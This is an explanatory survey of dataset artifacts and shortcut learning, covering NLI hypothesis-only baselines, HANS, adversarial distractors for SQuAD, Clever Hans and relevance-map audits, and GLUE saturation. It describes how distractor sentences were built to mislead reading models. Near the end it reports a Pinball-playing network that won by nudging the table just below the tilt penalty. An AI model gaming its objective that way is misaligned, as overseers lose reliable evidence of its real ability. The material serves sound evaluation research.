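The hypothesis-only model scored higher than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains relative to that baseline were largest where workers had written the hypotheses, but four other datasets also contained clues to the label, for different reasons. The creators of FN+, for example, replaced words in a sentence with possible paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced bad grammar. When Poliak and colleagues examined 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labeled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it had correctly labeled as entailed.

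SPR is a more debatable case. Its hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise. The model saw only the hypotheses and scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. Poliak and colleagues do not call this cheating, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. But the dataset tests inference only on items that a reader cannot answer without the premise.

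The lack of a gain on the other four datasets does not show that they are good tests. On DPR, which is about what pronouns refer to, the models of the time learned nothing useful with or without the premise. The best published model given both sentences had also scored only 49.5%.

### HANS and three rules of thumb

A hypothesis-only test cannot detect cues that depend on both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three of these, each a heuristic, or rule of thumb that often gives the right answer but is not a valid inference. The simplest is that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", this works for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but fails for "The judge paid the actor".

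McCoy and colleagues had good reason to expect models to learn these rules, because the rules usually give the right label on MNLI's training pairs. They counted the pairs to which each heuristic applies, separating those it labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. The counts overlap because each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| The premise entails any hypothesis that is ... | Example where this fails | MNLI training pairs for | Against |
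|---|---|---|---|
| made up of its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of it (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label for 89% of the pairs to which it applies. The 261 pairs that contradict it may do little to stop a model from relying on it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the heuristic.

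McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. The vocabulary is simple and every sentence is plausible, so a model cannot find the answer by rejecting absurd hypotheses. The two labels are entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing would score 50%.

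They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic was right:

| Heuristic | BERT where it gives the right answer | BERT where it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average about 55%, slightly better than guessing, but BERT's errors were consistent because it almost always answered "entailment". On passive sentences, it was right every time the hypothesis restated the premise in the active voice and wrong every time the hypothesis reversed who did what to whom. The other three models did even worse on average on the misleading templates. The BERT figures are for a single fine-tuned copy, and other copies can do considerably better or worse on HANS.

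HANS is difficult, but people can do well on it. Three linguists who did not know the dataset scored 97%. Some of its sentences are awkward, though, and 95 online workers averaged only 76%, even after 105 others who failed simple control questions were excluded. Nangia and Bowman had measured 92% for such workers on MNLI. The HANS workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were not following the heuristics.

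### More training examples

McCoy and colleagues thought BERT was probably capable of the task. Other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the grammatical information it needed but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. They therefore enlarged the training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 examples that were built from the HANS templates but did not appear in HANS itself. After this training, BERT got nearly every HANS example right.

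The model's MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone choosing between the two versions by that score would have seen little difference, although one of them reliably confused the payer with the person paid.

To test whether the new version of BERT had only memorized the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from training and tested it on those. On sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", where the secretary, not the senator, saw the actor, BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though it had trained on none of that type. But when they withheld the passives that do entail their hypotheses, accuracy on these fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had probably learned a new false rule from the remaining examples, that passive premises never entail anything.

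On a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the added training raised accuracy on examples with misleading word overlap from 28% to 73% when they were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. The method can at least partly repair a fault, but only if someone knows about the fault and can write thousands of examples of it.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

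Researchers had evidence of a similar weakness on SQuAD months before results on that test led to headlines about machines that read better than people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph and asked the same question. The added sentence resembled the question but did not answer it.

In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph. A model that had answered correctly then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

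A program drafted each distracting sentence. It replaced words in the question with their opposites and names with similar ones, picked a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and turned the result into a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Online workers then corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

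Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 questions after adding a distracting sentence to each passage, and the average F1 score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. This drop exaggerates the contrast with people, because the procedure tried up to five sentences for each question and kept the one that hurt the model most. People tested in the same way also lost 13 points, largely because repeated tries gave them more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

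The fairer comparison uses one randomly chosen sentence per question. People's score fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%, while the models' average fell to about 47%. Jia and Liang used the same sentences for every model, and nobody designed them with knowledge of the 12 models tested only at the end.

The ranking changed as well. BiDAF's ensemble fell from third on the original questions to twelfth on those with the most harmful distractors. Two versions of the Mnemonic Reader model rose from fourth and seventh to the top two places. Jia and Liang suggest that a layer linking distant parts of the paragraph helped these models find all the evidence for the right answer. With only 1,000 questions, small differences in rank mean little, but the two versions led all the others by about six points.

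These models kept matching words even when the meaning had changed, which is the opposite of the weakness that adversarial images exploit. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, a 2018 follow-up, explains that training on the distractors, an obvious remedy, can teach a model to ignore them without reading any better. The paper therefore puts the distractors at random positions and uses a wider range of fake answers.

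### The word "not" in arguments

BERT came out the year after Jia and Liang's paper and did far better than earlier models on most language tests. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised by how well it did on one of them. Each item in the test has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. For example, if the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it, the right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

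In its best run, BERT chose the right warrant 77% of the time, compared with an average of about 80% for people without training. Yet the task seems to require knowing what a search engine is and how consumer choice relates to monopoly, and BERT had only 1,210 training examples.

Niven and Kao found that certain words in the warrants, especially "not", predicted the answer. When only one of the two warrants contained "not", that warrant was correct 65% of the time in the training data but only 52% of the time in the test data, so this word alone cannot explain BERT's score. There were many other cues, however, and a version of BERT given only the two warrants, without the rest of the argument, still scored 71%.

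That left six points to explain. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao sum these gains and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. The sum is weak evidence for this because each figure is the best of many training runs, results varied a good deal between runs, and gains from different cues need not add up.

Niven and Kao's second experiment provides much stronger evidence. The wrong warrant in each item supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one. They added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each word in the warrants appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50% on this balanced test, and its best run reached 53%. If it had understood even a fraction of the arguments,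 it should have kept some of its earlier advantage over chance.

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" (Niven and Kao, 2019) concludes that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The evidence supports that for BERT trained on the small Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task dataset, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from data without the spurious statistical cues.

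### Does a model use the cue?

Unlike the balanced test and HANS, a hypothesis-only classifier tests the data rather than the model, yet many people have used it to draw conclusions about models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI models that judge why other AI systems failed, warns that a successful test on part of the input shows that a cue exists, not that a model uses it. The study instead moves the cue within an example and leaves the rest unchanged, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

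Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training an NLI model to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. A student who sees only half of each example has to cheat, but one who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

They tested this on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on SNLI. They took test items that a simple model had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone or from a crude word count, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this by placing her in a green field, while in the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara. Because the hypothesis is unchanged, a model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and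 be wrong every time.

RoBERTa was right on about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items, well below its 91% on ordinary ones but far enough above zero to show that it used the premise most of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger write that it consistently achieved more than 70%, but its accuracy was only 42% when they turned neutral items into entailments. With just 50 such items, that is not clearly better than guessing among three labels. Accuracy on the other five kinds of change was between 76% and 90%.

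In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test on ten datasets for four tasks. For NLI, they replaced an item's premise with one from an unrelated item and checked whether the model changed its answer. If "The other men shuffled" becomes "The dog barked", the premise no longer implies anything about the men. How often models failed to change their answers depended largely on the dataset. Training models on examples with swapped premises often made them more sensitive to the premise.

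Neither experiment shows that a model reasons correctly from the premise. A model that relies on lexical overlap would also pass the swapped-premise test, because an unrelated premise shares few words with the hypothesis. BERT failed on HANS because it used the premise in the wrong way. Srikanth and Rudinger accept this and claim only that using the whole input is necessary for inference.

A partial-input model's failure is just as easy to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this with an absurd version of SNLI. They copied each item three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, because it sees the same sentence with three different labels. A model that sees both sentences can get every item right by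 reading the label in the premise.

Feng and colleagues also found a less artificial case in SNLI itself, where a hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, so the model could now correctly classify 15% of the items that had looked hard. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". Children in captions that end in "camera" are usually smiling at it, so the label is likely to be contradiction. That inference is not unreasonable, but it has little to do with what the premise states about this boy.

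Dataset builders who keep only the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong may still leave plenty of cues for a stronger model. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a test of choosing how a situation continues. Its creators filtered out items that simple models could solve, but BERT solved the test easily soon afterward.

### Old failures and newer models

Samuel Bowman helped create SNLI, MultiNLI and GLUE, and was one of the researchers who exposed the artifacts in the first two. In 2021 he warned his colleagues about underclaiming, his term for the opposite error to hype. Researchers who wanted to correct exaggerated claims about AI often cited failures of old models as if they applied to the latest ones. One of his examples was Jia and Liang's result, which later papers still cited as evidence of what language models could not do, although all 16 models tested were older than BERT.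 Bowman feared that such claims would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms.

Later models did better on the hard SNLI items. DIIN scored 72.7% on them in 2018, and in 2020 Liu and colleagues reported 80.3% for BERT and 82.7% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 91.7% on the whole test set, 9 points above its score on the hard items, whereas DIIN's gap was about 14 points. Most of the progress was real, but the artifacts still helped. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on Liu and colleagues' stricter set, where the giveaway patterns all point to the wrong label, and 98.9% on items where they all point to the right one.

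Later models also did much better on HANS than the BERT of 2019. In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa and a larger BERT improved on it without any HANS-like training examples, and they traced the improvement to the few MNLI pairs that contradict the heuristics. Chenglei Si and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored nearly as high on HANS as on MNLI. Near-zero accuracy on misleading sentences is therefore a result for particular models trained on MNLI and isn't evidence of a limit of language models in 2026. A high score from a current model would not prove much either, because the HANS examples have been on the internet since 2019 and the model may have been trained on them.

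A model can also score higher on an adversarial test because it performs better in general. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that its best BERT-based model also did best on Jia and Liang's distractors, but attributes this largely to the model's higher accuracy on normal questions. Judging whether a model has become more robust therefore requires looking at how far its score drops from the normal test to the adversarial one, as well as the adversarial score itself.

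Newer or larger models do not always rely more on the evidence. Elazar and colleagues found that as they put more worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on the test data improved, but its reliance on the full input, which the benchmark was supposed to measure, declined.

### When language models write the examples

Developers now often have language models generate training and test data, which costs less than hiring workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, checked whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training premises. Then they trained a BERT classifier on the generated hypotheses alone.

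The classifier scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human ones. Like the workers, the models replaced specific words with general ones for entailment and added feelings or intentions for neutral, but they repeated phrases far more often. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Some other giveaway words came from the examples in the instructions.

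GPT-4's labels were at least as good as those of SNLI's crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, but only 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's. A developer who checked labels one at a time would have judged GPT-4's dataset slightly better than the human one and missed the artifacts, which become visible only across many examples.

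All three models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately used their output without filtering it. Newer models with more varied instructions may produce less repetitive text. A developer can easily check the data by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the classifier does well, the data need more work. Even if it fails, there may still be cues that only a model given both sentences can detect, so the developer also needs test pairs in which changing the premise reverses the answer.

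## Clever Hans behavior

In 1904, psychologists in Berlin tested a horse named Hans by changing part of a question to see whether his answer changed. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping a front hoof, and he seemed able to add, work with fractions, spell, name the weekday of a date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst (1911) describes discovering that the questioners were unknowingly showing the horse when to stop tapping.

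In September 1904, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined Hans and his owner, von Osten. Each man watched a different part of von Osten's body. They found no signals and thought they could also rule out unintentional signs of any familiar kind. The group had set out only to decide whether von Osten was cheating, but many people took its report to mean that Hans could think, a conclusion Stumpf had not drawn. Stumpf led a second investigation that autumn, and Pfungst ran the experiments.

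Two explanations fit what spectators saw. Either Hans worked out the answers (A), or he picked up a cue from someone who knew them (C). By Bayes' rule,

P(A | data) / P(C | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | C)] · [P(A) / P(C)]

so an observation favors A only if A made it more probable than C did. When a questioner who knows the answer stands in full view, both explanations predict correct taps. The first factor on the right is then close to 1, and a hundred more correct answers would hardly change the odds. To separate A from C, an experimenter has to create conditions in which they predict different results.

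### Hiding the answer, then the questioner

Pfungst first arranged for the questioner not to know the answer. If Hans could calculate, this should have made no difference.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Show which placard has a given word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

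In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst repeated each addition with the answer known, which rules out hard sums or a bad day as the reason Hans failed.

Hiding the answer from the questioner did not always stop Hans from answering correctly. When Pfungst asked for the weekdays of various dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right. His keeper happened to be present and had known those four answers. Hans failed on dates too remote for the keeper to work out.

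Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse and stood to one side, where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner. When the questioner stepped into view and repeated the problem, Hans was right in 89% of 56 tests. Hans wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort does not explain the failures. In another 11 tests, nobody could tell whether he had looked around the edge of the blinders.

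An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how a weak control can mislead. Hans strained to see past them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to. Von Osten counted these as tests in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans would have been right about half the time without seeing anyone, and his supporters could have concluded that he did not need visual signs.

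Pfungst found the signs by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward a little to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

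Pfungst also played the horse's role in a laboratory. Twenty-five people each thought of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them. All but two made the same involuntary movement, which was seldom as large as a millimeter, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. He had particular trouble with the number 1, as Hans did. An animal that could count should find 1 the easiest number, so this error suggested that Hans was relying on the questioners.

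Von Osten had noticed Hans's trouble with the number 1 but drew no conclusion from it, and he attributed wrong answers to stubbornness. He also never asked a question that was ahead of his lesson plan. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had asked for the logarithm of 1,000, he would have been amazed to find that nothing was difficult for Hans. He could not discover this by asking only what he had taught. Held-out test images have the same limitation, because they usually contain the same cues as the training images and so cannot show that a model depends on those cues.

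### Cues, rules and observers

Researchers often treat "Clever Hans behavior" and "shortcut" as synonyms, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* does explicitly. That survey also describes Hans as reading facial expressions, although Pfungst found that the horse could still answer when the questioner's back was turned, because the signal came from the questioner's head movements.

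An artifact is a property of data, such as the word "not" appearing mostly in contradictions, while a shortcut is a property of the rule a model follows. Clever Hans behavior also involves an observer, who mistakes correct answers based on an unintended cue for evidence of the ability being tested.

An artifact in a dataset, a model's reliance on it, and an observer's false belief about the model can each occur without the others. A dataset may contain an artifact that a particular model ignores. When Pfungst made Hans tap 14, the horse relied on its usual cue, but Pfungst was not deceived. The remedies also differ. Cleaning a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, but an observer who learns what the model responds to can correct a false claim about it without changing the model.

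### Two classifiers with the same score for horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports a close parallel in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which a model has to detect 20 kinds of object. The paper compares a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC pictures. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that summarizes local patterns of edges in several regions of a picture and passes the summary to a simple linear classifier.

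The metric was average precision, which is 100% if a model ranks every picture that contains the object above every picture that does not. Across all 20 categories, the network scored clearly higher, at 72.12% against the older model's 59.99%. For horses, the scores were close, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model. Someone using these scores to look for the older model's weaknesses would have examined dogs, where it trailed by 34 points, rather than horses.

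To find out which parts of a picture each model used, Lapuschkin and colleagues computed relevance maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It divides a model's output among the pixels of one picture, in these steps:

1. Run the picture through the model and record the value of every neuron, including the final score for "horse".
2. Treat that score as the relevance of the output neuron.
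3. Divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value.
4. Repeat this layer by layer until the relevance reaches the pixels, then display it as a heatmap.

In symbols, if neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ to neuron j in the next layer, its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where k runs over all neurons that feed into j. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons below. They get 4 and 2. In this basic version nothing is lost on the way, so the relevance of all pixels adds up to the model's score. Positive values count as evidence for "horse" and negative values as evidence against it. In practice, researchers use several variants of the rule for different kinds of layer.

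The network's maps highlighted the horse and its rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures, in both the training and the test data, had such a tag because they came from the same website about horses. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

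Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

The tag cannot explain the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures did not have one. Many of the others came from riding competitions, and there the classifier responded to the wooden hurdles. It had similar habits with other objects:

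| Category | Fisher vector classifier | What its maps highlighted | Deep network | What its maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | source tag, hurdles, sometimes horse and rider | 81.60% | horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | water in the lower half | 77.20% | outline of the boat |
| Airplane | 79.08% | the airplane and plain sky above it | 88.08% | mostly the airplane |

The Fisher vector classifier counted a boat that blocked the view of the water as evidence against the label "boat". It labeled a shipwreck on land "airplane".

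Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models differed. The Fisher vector method describes each region of a picture separately, which makes it easy to learn a cue that always appears in the same corner. The network had already learned what animals and vehicles look like from ImageNet's much larger and more varied collection, so its better way of recognizing horses came from that earlier training. This gave it little advantage on the benchmark, where the two models' horse scores were nearly equal.

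### Finding strategies in thousands of maps

Nobody can study a heatmap for every picture in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. For one category, such as "horse", it works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, here a grid of 20 by 20 cells.
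3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Use the pattern of links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and assign each map to a group.
5. Have a person look at examples from each group and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix L = D − W has one eigenvalue of exactly 0 for each group that has no links to the rest. If the tag maps were linked only to one another, and the hurdle maps only to one another, each group would add one zero eigenvalue. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to 0. A sudden jump to larger eigenvalues, called the "eigengap", then indicates where to stop counting groups. Lapuschkin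 and colleagues used a rescaled version of L to compare categories of different sizes.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier detected horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by the hurdles, by the tag in upright pictures and by the tag in wide ones. Sorting the photographs themselves did not reveal these groups, because pictures with a tag may otherwise look different.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its relevance maps by eye for all 20 categories. One small group of airplane pictures had high relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network accepts only square pictures, so the developers had filled the empty strips above and below wide photographs by repeating the border pixels. For an airplane in flight, this usually produced smooth bands of blue, and the network had learned to treat these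 bands as a sign of an airplane.

To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the strips in other ways. On airplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "airplane", and random noise lowered it most. On pictures without airplanes, filling the strips with sky blue raised the score. The effect was stronger for wide pictures, whose strips are at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, whose strips are at the sides.

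Most of the relevance in airplane pictures was on the airplane itself, so the network did not depend mainly on the strips. But a developer who pointed a camera at the sky and fed the pictures to this network might get many false alarms. The benchmark score did not reveal this problem because the developers had prepared the test and training pictures in the same way.

### Do relevance maps explain a model's answers?

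Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that such explanations provide information that test scores lack. The source tag and the blue strips are strong evidence that relevance maps can help researchers find faults that scores don't reveal. It is less certain that a map alone correctly explains why a model gave its answer.

A relevance map shows where the evidence is in an image but not which feature the model used there. High relevance on a horse's flank could reflect a rule based on shape or one based on the texture of the coat. SpRAy groups maps by location, so it works best for cues that occupy a consistent place, such as a corner or an edge. It would probably miss a cue spread over the whole picture, such as a slight color cast from one camera.

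A map also cannot show whether a strategy is legitimate. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played the video game Pinball better than people. Its maps gave no relevance to the flippers because, as recordings showed, it steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. This strategy is excellent for scoring points in the video game but would probably end a game quickly on a real pinball table. An observer can correctly conclude that the network gets high scores, but concluding that it has learned to play pinball as people do would repeat von Osten's mistake.

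A more basic doubt is whether the maps depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular methods for producing heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and computed the maps again. The scrambled network no longer recognizes anything, so a map that explains its answers should change completely. Some methods passed this test, but others, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. These maps resembled the output of a simple program that traces the edges in a picture, and they looked convincing because people expect a network to rely on the outlines of objects.

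In 2020, Leon Sixt and colleagues reported that the maps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and several related methods hardly depended on a network's later layers. Those layers do the most to decide between categories, so such a map may show what the network detected in a picture but not why it answered "horse" instead of "cow".

These doubts weaken one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' arguments for LRP. They prefer it to an older method that highlights the pixels where a small change would most alter the score, partly because LRP's maps are sharper and match the objects in a game more closely. But Adebayo and colleagues showed that a map can look sensible to people and still be a poor guide to how the model works.

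The findings about the tag and the strips hold even if the maps are wrong. The maps indicated where to look, and editing the pictures then showed what changed the model's answer. Pfungst had worked in the same order, first noticing the head movements and then producing them deliberately.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' evidence is weaker where they rely on maps alone. Both models detected horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead of the hurdle, so the researchers conclude that the network did not use the hurdles. This is plausible, since a horse in mid-jump facing the camera may be easy to recognize. They could have tested it directly by removing the hurdles from the pictures and adding them to pictures without horses.

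Editing pictures can also mislead, because cutting something out leaves a patch that may be unlike anything in the training data, and the patch itself could change the model's answer, much as blinders could have upset the horse. The tag experiment partly controls for this, because the network received the same edited pictures and its output stayed the same. Filling the gap in several ways, as in the airplane experiment, is another good precaution. But an experimenter can only remove a cue after suspecting it, and relevance maps are most useful for suggesting which cues to test.

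### Models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labeled pictures. Many later models learn mostly from unlabeled data, and developers then build other systems on top of them. One might hope that a model with no labels to predict would be less likely to pick up cues like the source tag.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual, such as a damaged product. In a dataset where people had marked the defective pixels, the researchers compared those marks with the pixels that an explanation method identified as the reason for each model's decision. Every model tested sometimes flagged a picture because of something other than the defect, and each did so in its own way. The explanation method can also misidentify the pixels, so the exact mismatch rates depend on how well it works.

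In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann and colleagues report that such effects are widespread in models trained without labels. They used techniques based on LRP, so the doubts about relevance maps also apply to their findings wherever no direct test supports the maps. They are particularly concerned because many applications can be built on one such model, and each may inherit its reliance on a wrong cue.

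The work on anomaly detection also offers a partial remedy. The models relied on different wrong cues, so averaging their outputs reduced the effect and improved the results. Averaging cannot help when all the models have learned the same cue, which is likely if a source tag or a strip of padding appears throughout their shared data.

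## Saturation of GLUE and its successors

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates models. GLUE, released in 2018 as a test of general language understanding, was nearly saturated by the summer of 2019. Saturation can mean that models have acquired the ability being tested, so researchers can move on to something harder. It can also mean that the test has stopped measuring that ability, because models exploit cues in the data or because many of the remaining "mistakes" are errors in the answer key. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* points out that researchers had come to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress, which encouraged the first interpretation. The leaderboard looks the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

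### GLUE's first year

The best model in the GLUE paper averaged 70.0. It was trained on all nine tasks together and used word representations pretrained on a large body of text. Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

| System | Date | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the GLUE paper | 2018 | 70.0 |
| GPT | 2018 | 72.8 |
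| BERT | late 2018 | 80.5 |
| BigBird | May 24, 2019 | 83.9 |
| XLNet | early July 2019 | 88.4 |
| People | 2019 | 87.1 |

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019) reports that XLNet scored 1.3 points higher than people on average on GLUE and outscored them on four of its nine tasks.

Some of this progress was what GLUE's creators had hoped for. On RTE, an entailment task with only 2,500 training examples, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3%. A model can hardly learn that much from so few examples, so it must have used knowledge from other training.

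The rise on WNLI, the pronoun task, is harder to interpret. In May 2019 the best systems still scored only 65.1%. Within a few months, researchers raised accuracy to 90.4% by using rules of thumb to generate extra training examples. Because WNLI counts for a ninth of the average, this gain adds 2.8 points to a GLUE score. If XLNet got the full gain, it accounted for more than half of XLNet's 4.5-point lead over BigBird, and XLNet would have stayed below the human score without it.

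### SuperGLUE

Most of GLUE's creators had a successor ready by then. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly report on the field, dates the launch of SuperGLUE to May 2019. Its creators asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but BERT could not do well, and chose eight. In one of them, COPA, a model reads a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and chooses whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Two of the tasks, RTE and WSC, came from GLUE. WSC is the pronoun task that WNLI was based on, in a new format.

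People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the best BERT-based model averaged 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close because people scored perfectly on two tasks and around the mid-90s on three others.

Other researchers closed the average gap in 20 months. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ensemble of Microsoft's DeBERTa models topped the leaderboard on January 6, 2021, with 90.3. A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, a tenth of a point above people. These leads are too small to mean much, because the human scores on four of the eight tasks came from samples of only 100 examples. The AI Index also warned that a higher average did not mean models had passed people on every task. In 2023 people still scored higher on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with 80.0 against 77.7 for the best of the leading systems.

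### Evidence from the diagnostic set

If models had acquired the ability, they should also have done well on other tests of it. GLUE came with such a test, an expert-written diagnostic set on which uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The highest score in the GLUE paper was 0.28, and models had reached 0.42 by mid-2019, compared with 0.80 for people. The gap between models and people disappeared on the main benchmark but shrank by only about a quarter on the diagnostic set, from 0.52 to 0.38. Models did worse than guessing on some kinds of sentences, including those that depend on the word "or".

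This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people who took the diagnostic test were language researchers rather than crowdworkers, and its creators did not design it to represent ordinary text. But the comparison shows that a model could reach the human average on GLUE without handling much of the grammar and logic that GLUE's creators considered important.

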